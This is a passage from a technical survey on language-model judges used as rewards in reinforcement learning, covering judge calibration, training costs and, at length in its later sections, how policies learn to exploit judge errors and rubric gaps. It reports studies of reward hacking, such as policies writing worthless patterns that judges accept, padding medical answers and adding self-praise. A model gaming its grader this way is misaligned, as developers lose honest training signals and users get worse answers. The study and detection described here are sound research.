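Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that models become more confident with search and less confident with code. They had Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, answer questions and state its confidence. They compared the plain model with one prompted to use a tool and one trained by reinforcement learning to use it. The table shows average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

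| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Their explanation is that code can fail visibly. A crash shows the model that something is wrong, but a search nearly always returns some text, and the model takes the fact that it searched as a reason to be sure.

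The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because the model searched only on factual questions and ran code only on mathematics. Code also left the model badly overconfident, with an average confidence of at least 0.87 in answers that were all wrong. A judge checks someone else's answer, which may change how it reads the evidence. Still, the search result fits Ma, Wang and colleagues' finding that judges readily follow a wrong reference.

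Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately. They began with the RLCR reward, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.091 with RLCR, compared with 0.528 with ordinary search training, but its accuracy was 22.3% instead of 43.1%. RLCR gives little incentive to be right on hard questions. A model that has a 20% chance of being right, and reports that confidence, expects only 0.04 more reward than it would get for a hopeless answer with zero confidence.

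Their replacement keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart. With a stated confidence of $q$, the model gets

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. Accuracy recovered to 45.5%, but ECE was still 0.303. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the stated confidence that maximizes expected reward is $\beta_1 p / (\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p))$, which equals $p$ only if the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal. If $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, the model earns the most by stating a confidence of 0.67 in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right.

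The same reward improved the calibration of a model that runs code. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but only from 0.692 to 0.573 on the much harder AIME 2024. As with RLCR, a judge needs this reward less, because it doesn't write an answer of its own that it could make worse.

### Combining calibration, reasoning and tools

No developer appears to have published a judge trained for calibration, written reasoning and tool use together.

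| System | Task | Calibration | Written reasoning | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Grades answers | Platt scaling | No | No |
| *Calibrated Reasoning* | Grades answers | Reports better-calibrated ratings | Yes | None reported |
| TIR-Judge, by Xu and colleagues | Grades answers | Not part of the reward | Yes | Code |
| Xuan and colleagues | Answers questions | Part of the reward | Yes | Search or code |

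One way to fill the gap would be to keep TIR-Judge's loop of reasoning and running code, but train the judge with a Brier penalty to finish with a probability. This penalty would also reward useful tool calls without a separate bonus. In the example above, a judge that stops at 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.24. Running the good check first lowers this to 0.05, and running the weak search first lowers it to 0.21. The irrelevant check leaves it at 0.24, even if the judge correctly ignores the result.

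The penalty is less effective at correcting slight overconfidence. After a pass on the good check, stating 1.0 instead of 0.94 adds only 0.004 to the expected penalty, which random variation between runs could easily hide. A developer would therefore probably still need to fit a correction afterwards, using labeled answers from the policy the judge will train.

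## What an elaborate judge costs during training

Evaluating one agent with an elaborate judge costs a few dollars, but in training the judge has to grade hundreds of answers at every step. The fees for one step are

$$\text{fees per step} = P \times G \times \frac{C}{b} \times k \times c$$

where $P$ is the number of prompts, $G$ the number of answers to each, $C$ the number of criteria per answer, $b$ the number of criteria the judge grades in one session, $k$ the number of times it runs each session, and $c$ the price of a session. That price rises with the amount of text the judge reads and writes, so it depends on $b$ too.

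### A worked example

Running Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 100 personal-assistant tasks that Sanayei and colleagues used cost $297.69, or about $2.98 per task and 11.5 cents per criterion. A training step with 256 answers (32 prompts with 8 answers each, as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs) would cost about $762 at the same cost per task, and a hundred such steps would cost about $76,000.

The published price covers every call to a language model, including those that group the criteria and check claims. It leaves out the agent's work, the machines that run the judge's code, and human labels. The next table shows the same calculation for other judges and for two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna.

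| Judge and model | F1 | 100 tasks | One step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archipelago, Sol | 0.92 | $2,058 | $5,268 | $526,800 |
| Gandalf, Sol | 0.92 | $388 | $994 | $99,400 |
| Sauron, Sol | 0.96 | $298 | $762 | $76,200 |
| AutoRubric, Sol | 0.65 | $76 | $195 | $19,500 |
| Sauron, Terra | 0.94 | $64 | $165 | $16,500 |
| Sauron, Luna | 0.91 | $7.80 | $20 | $2,000 |

Judges that read short answers without tools are much cheaper. Suppose a model costs $0.50 per million tokens it reads and $5 per million it writes, and each call reads 1,500 tokens. These prices are only an illustration. For 256 answers per step, they give:

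| Judge | One step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One pass without reasoning, in both orders of the options | $0.38 | $38 |
| Ten analyses of 1,000 tokens each | $14.72 | $1,472 |
| Ten analyses for each of 26 criteria | $383 | $38,300 |

Repeated reasoning costs about 38 times as much as a single pass in each order. If the judge also repeats it for every criterion, the cost rises to half of Sauron's, even though this judge doesn't open any files.

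### Waiting for the scores

The policy can't update until it has its rewards, and GRPO needs scores for a whole group before it can compute the advantage of any response in that group. Running generation, scoring and training in sequence can therefore leave processors idle, as *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

A small judge adds little delay. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed the training of a 14-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. Writing the answers took 71% of each step, scoring them took 7%, and updating the policy took 22%. If the judge took ten times as long, each step would last 63% longer.

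An agentic judge can be far slower than that. When Sanayei and colleagues graded up to eight tasks at once, Sauron took 3.6 minutes for ten tasks and Gandalf took 7.8. At Sauron's rate, grading 256 answers would take about 92 minutes, which adds up to more than six days of waiting over 100 steps. Leaving 32 processors idle for those 92 minutes, at an assumed $2 an hour each, would add about $98 to the cost of a step. Grading more answers at once shortens the wait, as long as the model's provider allows that many simultaneous calls.

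The developer can also start scoring each answer as soon as the policy finishes it. The longest answers in Gao and colleagues' data were 25 to 32 times as long as the median, so the judge can score most answers while the policy is still writing the last few. Their system does this and adjusts the judge's share of the processors and the time limits for running code. They report that these measures made training 23.9% faster on average. The policy still learns only from its latest answers, but it has to wait for the judge to score the last answer.

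Asynchronous training removes more of the wait by letting the policy update on answers from its earlier versions. *DORA* (2026) describes a limit on how many versions old an answer may be. If the limit is two and judging takes as long as three updates, the policy must still wait. Gao and colleagues warn that training on old answers often lowers accuracy. But *Part II* (2025), which presents the ROLL Flash system, claims that asynchronous training can be faster without making the policy worse. Both teams are promoting their own systems, so a developer should test asynchronous training on the task at hand.

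### Sandboxes and labels

Dücker and colleagues' prices for Gandalf exclude the sandboxes, the isolated environments where the judge opens files and runs code. Gandalf works on a fresh copy of the files in each session, so a training step of 256 answers with two sessions per answer needs 512 copies.

The human labels used to check a judge can cost more than the judge's own grading. Two bankers each judged all 2,464 criteria in BankerVerifierBench, and the budget for this work limited the benchmark to 24 tasks. If, hypothetically, each verdict took two minutes and a banker cost $100 an hour, the labels would cost about $16,400, not counting a senior reviewer's time. Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash graded the same criteria for $9.81. A developer doesn't pay for labels at every training step, but needs new ones to check the judge when the policy starts writing different kinds of answers.

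### Grading criteria together

Grading each criterion in a separate call means paying to process the same evidence many times. On one banking task, AutoRubric sent GPT-5.4 the full action log for every criterion, about 357,000 tokens each time. That task cost $189, and Dücker and colleagues stopped the run. Even with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, AutoRubric's grading cost 5.6 times as much as the agents' work. Gandalf's grading cost 0.7 times as much as the agents' work.

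They also varied how many criteria Gandalf graded per session. The last column converts their prices to a step of 256 answers.

| Criteria per session | F1 | All 24 tasks | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 | $105 |
| About 51 | 0.862 | $10.16 | $108 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 | $166 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 | $274 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 | $460 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 | $766 |

Cutting the criteria per session from eight to four adds about 308 sessions and $28.75, or about 9 cents per added session, largely because the judge has to inspect the same files again. Batches smaller than 16 criteria cost more but were no more accurate. Very large batches are slightly less accurate, and if the judge misreads a file, the mistake can affect every criterion in the session.

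Sauron also saves money by grouping criteria that share evidence. When Sanayei and colleagues gave each criterion its own session, the cost rose by 63% and F1 fell by 0.01, so grouping had no measurable downside. Switching off the checks on the investigator's claims saved 40% but lowered F1 by 0.03. Using a program for exact claims saved only 1%, because few claims were exact.

These savings depend on the task. On TRAIL, where the judge often has to read a whole log to rule out one type of error, Sauron cost $841 and Gandalf $441.

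### Cheaper models and distilled judges

Gandalf's cost also depends heavily on the choice of model. The prices below cover all 24 banking tasks, with two sessions per task.

| Model | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.895 | $48.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | $49.46 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.883 | $14.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.866 | $45.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | $9.81 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | $19.83 |
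| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.847 | $7.58 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.719 | $6.16 |

On these tasks, switching to a better model was a cheaper way to raise F1 than cutting the number of criteria per session. Switching from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.4-Mini raised F1 by 0.019 for about $4, while keeping Gemini 3 Flash and cutting the sessions to 16 criteria raised it by 0.018 for about $16.

The price per token is a poor guide to the total cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 1.5 times as many calls as Gemini 3.1 Pro and used more text in each, so it cost slightly more overall. The software around the model also affects the cost. RewardKit, the similar judge from another team, cost 24–44% less than Gandalf with the same models. Its F1 was 0.012 lower than Gandalf's with GPT-5.4 and about the same with the other three models.

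Distillation lets a small model do a larger one's grading. Yu and colleagues needed only 2,000 examples to train their 8-billion-parameter judge, which checks a whole rubric in one call. Their training run used 256 answers per step for about 90 steps, and the judge checked each answer against two rubrics, for a total of about 46,000 calls. With one call per criterion, the run would have needed more than 400,000.

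Yu and colleagues measured the distilled judge's accuracy on examples from the same dataset as its training data. A developer who uses this judge gives up some of the large model's ability to handle unfamiliar answers, and the policy is likely to produce such answers as it changes.

### Passing on only the doubtful cases

A two-stage judge scores every answer with a cheap judge and sends only the doubtful ones to an expensive judge. If Luna graded every answer and Sol regraded a fifth of them, the cost per answer would be $0.08 + 0.2 × $2.98, or about $0.67. A training step would then cost about $172 instead of $762.

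The savings are harder to get with long rubrics. If the simple judge is unsure about a random 5% of criteria, 74% of answers graded on 26 criteria will have at least one it is unsure about. The developer therefore has to send single criteria, rather than whole answers, to the elaborate judge, which loses some of the benefit of grouping criteria.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on pairs of answers. Their first stage is a reward model that takes little compute because it compares two answers in one pass. The potential gain from a stronger judge is large on difficult pairs. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a leading scalar reward model chose correctly 46.6% of the time, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so 78.9% of the time.

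Their reward model computes a difference in quality, $g$, and divides it by a measure of its own unfamiliarity with the pair:

$$p = \frac{g}{u}, \qquad u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and both answers, $\Sigma$ is a matrix computed from the training pairs, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The value of $u$ grows as the pair becomes less like the training data. When $u$ passes a threshold, the program sends the pair to the elaborate judge.

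Xu, Lu and colleagues use $u$ for this decision because a $g$ near zero may only mean that people disagree about the two answers, and a stronger judge can't resolve a difference in taste. But if a criterion has a definite answer, such as whether a total is correct, a probability near 0.5 usually means that the weaker judge lacks information that a judge with tools may be able to find.

With the same number of calls to the elaborate judge, choosing pairs by $u$ produced more accurate preferences and better policies than choosing them at random. But comparing pairs limits how many calls the program can save. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so if the program sends more than eight pairs to the elaborate judge, it makes more calls than it would by scoring each answer once.

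Calibration matters for setting the threshold. Suppose avoiding a wrong verdict is worth $0.50 to the developer, and a check that is always right costs $0.05. The check pays off when the chance of an error is above 10%, so the developer should check every verdict with a confidence below 0.9. If the judge is overconfident, and its verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 are wrong 20% of the time, this rule leaves them all unchecked, although checking each would be worth twice its price. If the judge is underconfident, the developer pays to check too many verdicts that are almost certainly right.

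If the judge passes on a fixed share of its verdicts, such as the least certain fifth, it only has to rank them correctly by how likely they are to be wrong. But the right share varies between subjects and changes as the policy learns, and calibrated probabilities show how large it should be. A reasoning judge that gives nearly every verdict a probability above 0.999 provides little basis for ranking verdicts or choosing the share.

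Even a good threshold misses the cases where the simpler judge is confident but wrong. To estimate how common they are, the developer can also send the elaborate judge a small random sample of confident verdicts.

### Stopping repeated runs early

A developer who takes the majority verdict of nine runs can stop as soon as five agree, since the remaining runs can't change the verdict. This takes an average of 5.3 runs if the judge returns "met" 95% of the time, and 7.5 if its verdicts are evenly split.

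Early stopping loses information if the reward is the share of "met" verdicts. A judge that returns "met" 80% of the time has a 33% chance of stopping after five identical verdicts, which gives a share of 1.0. All nine runs would return "met" only 13% of the time. Stopping early therefore pushes scores toward the ends of the scale and makes them look more certain than they are.

### When a cheap judge is a false economy

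Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in Gandalf saves $3.65 on the 24 banking tasks. The agents' work on those tasks cost $14.36, so the total falls by only 15%, while F1 drops from 0.864 to 0.719. Saving money on grading makes less sense when the answers are more expensive to produce.

Even purely random grading errors make training more expensive. Suppose a judge gets 10% of yes/no verdicts wrong at random, and half of the answers are good. The average gap in reward between good and bad answers shrinks by 20%, so the policy needs about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many answers to get an equally clear signal. At an average of $0.60 per banking task, the extra answers would add about $0.34 per original answer, close to the $0.41 it costs to grade one with Gandalf.

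Extra answers don't correct systematic errors, which F1 can hide. Sauron's F1 falls only from 0.96 to 0.91 when Luna replaces Sol, but the number of unmet criteria it wrongly credits triples from 21 to 63. In Gandalf, the stricter GPT-6.1-Sol costs twice as much as Gemini 3 Flash but may well be the better choice for training because it gives far less undeserved credit.

Using Sol instead of Luna in Sauron adds about $74,000 over 100 steps. If repeating a failed run would cost $500,000, Sol is worth the money only if it lowers the chance of failure by at least 15 percentage points. A developer who doubts that Sol would help that much could train with Luna and have Sol regrade every twentieth step, for about $3,800 per run. This would reveal a growing gap between the two judges' scores, but not the mistakes that both judges make.

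## How training exploits a judge's mistakes and gaps in its criteria

A policy can earn undeserved reward when the judge misapplies the rubric or when the rubric leaves something out. With the rubric for the parent's question about a child with a fever, the judge might credit an answer with hydration advice it doesn't contain, a mistake a better judge could avoid. Or the judge might apply all four criteria correctly to an answer that recommends three times the safe dose of paracetamol. Aspirin is the only drug the rubric mentions, so this answer can still get the full reward, and no judge that keeps to the rubric can prevent that.

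Mahmoud and colleagues measured both failures in the study that supplied the judges' error rates in the first section.

### A weak judge and a strong one

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science prompts, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The panel also graded the policy's test answers at regular checkpoints, using the same rubrics and instructions as the judge, but its verdicts never affected the reward. A gap between the panel's scores and the judge's therefore comes from the judge and not from the rubric.

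To separate exploitation from real improvement, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion for 300 test prompts, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 3/10.

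| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel judged that about two thirds of what the policy had newly learned to get credit for was wrong. When the researchers repeated the run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

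The rate could also rise without any exploitation, because real improvement slows. Suppose the judge's random errors produce 39 false new credits between any two checkpoints, and real improvement produces 61 true ones, so the rate is 39%. If real improvement then slows to 21 new credits, the rate rises to 65% although the judge makes no more errors than before. But random errors come and go between checkpoints, so they wouldn't keep raising the total reward. In the medical run, the weak judge's reward was still climbing near the end of training, while the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell back to 0.36 by step 450. The policy improved at first, and later gained mostly from the judge's mistakes.

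Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count a credit as exploitation only when all three panel models reject it. The rates are lower bounds only if those unanimous rejections are right. On about 3,200 verdicts by human experts in each subject, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, matched the experts about as well as the panel models did. Some of the 15–28% counted as exploitation of the strong judge may therefore be errors by the panel. The evidence against the weak judge is more reliable, because that judge matched the experts less well.

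### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The researchers collected 53,447 of these false credits and had GPT-5.4 describe the error in each. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples in the table are invented to fit the fever question.

| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credits a requirement with several parts when only some are met | 36.0% | The criterion asks for fluids and signs of dehydration, and the answer covers only fluids |
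| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice to offer drinks often, and the answer says to keep the child comfortable |
| Accepts the right topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the temperature at which a newborn needs urgent care, and the answer says that fevers in babies can be serious |

The weak judge produced about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training.

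In a third of all cases, the judge credited an "A and B" requirement when only one half was met. It was already prompted to credit a criterion only if every part was met, so a stricter instruction probably wouldn't help much. Splitting such criteria in two would prevent this error but make the rubric longer.

### An outside check and a warning signal

As a check on these results, GPT-4.1 graded both medical policies on 1,000 cases from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

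| Training step | Weak judge's policy | Strong judge's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%). The other policy kept nearly all of its gain. HealthBench is still a rubric applied by a language model, so it tests for the judge's mistakes better than for gaps in the criteria.

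Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sampled ten answers to each test prompt, and measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

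Here $\ell$ is the mean log-probability per token. The average is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it would write with the rubric. In both runs with the weak judge, $\Delta$ peaked midway through training and then stalled or reversed, while the judge's reward gave no reason to stop. In all four runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97.

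The signal works because the policy writes much better answers, by the panel's grading, when it can see the rubric. On medical prompts, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. But $\Delta$ compares the policy only with answers that follow the rubric. If the rubric omits something, those answers may omit it too, and the signal will not reveal the resulting drop in quality.

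### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

To test for such gaps, the researchers compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%.

| Rating without a rubric, 1 to 7 | Original model | After training |
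|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model covered more and did everything else worse. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics encouraged this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require the answer to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list facts that a good answer should include than to list all the ways an answer could mislead someone. During training, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

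Even the criteria on correctness give a weak incentive, because most are yes/no questions about the whole answer. An answer with one false statement has already failed "contains no medically incorrect statements", so a second doesn't lower the score further, and the sentence containing it may earn credit under another criterion. The original model met only 36% of these criteria, so for most prompts it had already lost the points. Deducting points for each false claim would preserve the incentive, but the judge would then have to find and check each claim.

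Longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. For a given prompt, meeting more of the "contains" criteria correlated with the number of false claims (0.20) but hardly at all with the share of claims that were false. The researchers didn't retrain the policy with different rubrics, so these correlations don't establish the cause.

The comparison also depends on the criteria the panel used without a rubric. The panel was instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they count against the kind of answer that the rubrics had encouraged. No doctors made the comparison. A patient who wanted a thorough answer might well prefer the trained model more often than the panel did.

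Quality still fell less with a stronger judge. In the medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best of these four runs, the trained model beat the original in only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the direction was the same every time.

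### Which mistake the policy finds first

Most judges have many flaws, and a developer who can't fix them all needs to know which matter most. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted this before training began. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on mathematics problems, with judges that compared each answer with a reference solution. They studied 14 patterns of answer that contain no real mathematics but that such judges sometimes accept as correct.

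A pattern can spread only if the policy happens to write it and the judge happens to accept it. The researchers multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in these runs), $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and $f$ is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is how many times per step the judge would reward the pattern at the start of training.

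Two of their runs used the same judge and show why both rates matter:

| Run | Pattern | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | |

In the first run, the policy exploited A even though the judge accepted B more often. In the second run, it exploited B even though it initially wrote C more often.

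The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and the policy exploited the judge in 12 of them. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of these runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicts well whether the policy will exploit a given pattern at all, with an AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.974 for exposure. How often the policy writes a pattern therefore matters mainly for predicting which pattern it exploits first.

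Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began at a step equal to about 280 divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure halved the delay. In six later runs, including the two in the table, it began somewhat earlier, at 62–73% of the predicted step.

In several runs, the policy later switched from its first pattern to one that the judge accepted more often. Once most answers in a group show the same pattern, they get similar rewards, and only a pattern that earns a higher reward has a positive advantage on average.

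### Hard prompts and accurate judges

The researchers ran 12 pairs of training runs, and the runs in each pair differed only in how difficult the problems were. The policy exploited the judge in seven of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy ones. Hard problems were those the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training, and easy problems were those it had solved five to seven times.

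The advantage formula explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group and gives 1 or 0, an accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about 21% of answers on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones, so an accepted answer received an advantage of 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.75 on an easy one. The same worthless answer therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage when the problem was hard. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, but the advantage would still be more than twice as large on hard problems.

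A pattern also has to score above its group's average to be reinforced. If the judge accepts a worthless pattern 61% of the time and ordinary answers to easy problems 64% of the time, training on those problems makes the pattern less common. On hard problems, the judge accepts the pattern more often than honest attempts. This is a problem for developers because hard problems are where a policy has the most left to learn.

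Higher accuracy didn't prevent the policy from exploiting a judge. One judge in the study, a fine-tuned version of another, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the original. But the fine-tuned judge accepted two of the worthless patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. Ordinary answers almost never contain these patterns, so testing a judge on ordinary answers can't show how it treats the patterns.

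Larger judges were not always harder to fool. A judge with 35 billion parameters accepted one meaningless string on 85% of problems. A specialized judge with 0.5 billion parameters accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited this judge.

### How artificial the patterns were

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples that contained them, because the original policy rarely produced them. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers showed any of the patterns, which corresponds to an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one. By the timing formula, such a flaw would take hold after around 10,000 steps, though nobody has tested the formula that far out. The planted examples replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs and 3–3.8% in the six later runs. Three control runs without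 planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

The experiment is good evidence about which of several available flaws a policy exploits first, but it doesn't show how often a policy finds a flaw unaided. The paper cites earlier training runs in which a policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge, so this does happen. The study also covers only one small policy and one kind of task. An essay-writing policy has many more ways to go wrong, and for most of them nobody has a program that can recognize the pattern and measure $p$.

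### Flaws that come with good answers

The planted patterns had nothing to do with solving the problem, but a judge of essays or medical advice is more likely to overrate something that good answers also contain. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving a judge known biases. One model scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 whenever it found a chosen feature, such as particular words, a kindly blessing, a fixed layout or praise of the answer itself. The researchers could then track the two scores separately.

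The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on each of the four features in two tasks. In six of the eight runs, the bonus kept growing while the ordinary score fell or stalled. How long this took depended on how the feature related to success at the start, which they measured by dividing the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means that successful answers are more likely to have the feature.

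| Task | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | 1.02 | 68 |

When a feature is common in good answers, training reinforces it along with them, and the policy soon writes it often enough for the bonus to drive further increases. If the feature appears mostly in bad answers, learning to write better answers suppresses it for a while. There are only six data points, and the features differ in other ways, but their order is the same in both tasks.

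These timings also show how long a test has to run. Four of the six runs still showed no exploitation after step 100, where Agnihotri and Kapoor's run with a calibrated judge ended.

Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the health policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4. A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most real biases, so real runs may go wrong more slowly.

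### Auditing the judge and the rubric first

Developers can measure exposure before a training run. Lyu and colleagues did this by sampling 4,000 answers from each starting policy, about 5% of the number one run produces. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 answers, its true share is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, so its exposure is at most about 0.19 in their setup. Every pattern that the policies exploited in the main runs started with an exposure of at least 1.92.

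Fixing one flaw may accomplish little. In four further runs, the researchers blocked a single pattern with a rule. In two, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and it exploited another instead, only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original run. Replacing a judge that accepts many worthless patterns is likely to work better than patching it.

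An audit also tests only the patterns that someone thought to include. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes an automatic search for others. The search runs a faulty checker alongside a strict one and looks for outputs that only the faulty one accepts. This worked in small experiments with mathematics, tool calls and simple programs, where a strict checker is available. For essays, the strict checker would have to be a stronger judge or a person.

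Rubrics need a different kind of audit, because their faults are omissions. In *RubricArmor* (2026), language models alternate between writing a poor answer that the current rubric scores highly and revising the rubric to catch the defect. In reinforcement learning, the resulting rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings across three policies. The procedure takes several rounds of model calls for each rubric, but the developer only has to run it once. It also relies on a language model to confirm that the answer is poor, so the rubric won't cover defects that this model can't recognize.

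### Watching with other judges

A judge that plays no part in the reward, preferably from a different model family, can show during the run when the training judge's scores no longer reflect quality. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), whenever judges from two families disagreed, the one from the same family as the reward judge was more lenient. But the judge from the other family measured a larger improvement in the agent, 0.129 compared with 0.069, so leniency didn't explain the gain in this case. The check was small, with 48 hand-labeled examples and 12 rescored tasks, and the researchers had optimized the agent's prompt rather than its weights.

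An outside judge can miss the problem if it uses the training judge's rubric, because it then has the same gaps, so the developer also needs some comparisons without a rubric. It can also miss the problem if it shares the training judge's weaknesses. Both scores then rise together, as they did for the policies that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained with reasoning judges. The judge in Arena-Hard, a language model that picks the better of two answers, missed a similar problem in a policy that Wang, Hao and colleagues trained with the bonus for self-praise. That policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 without the bonus, but only 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 without the bonus.

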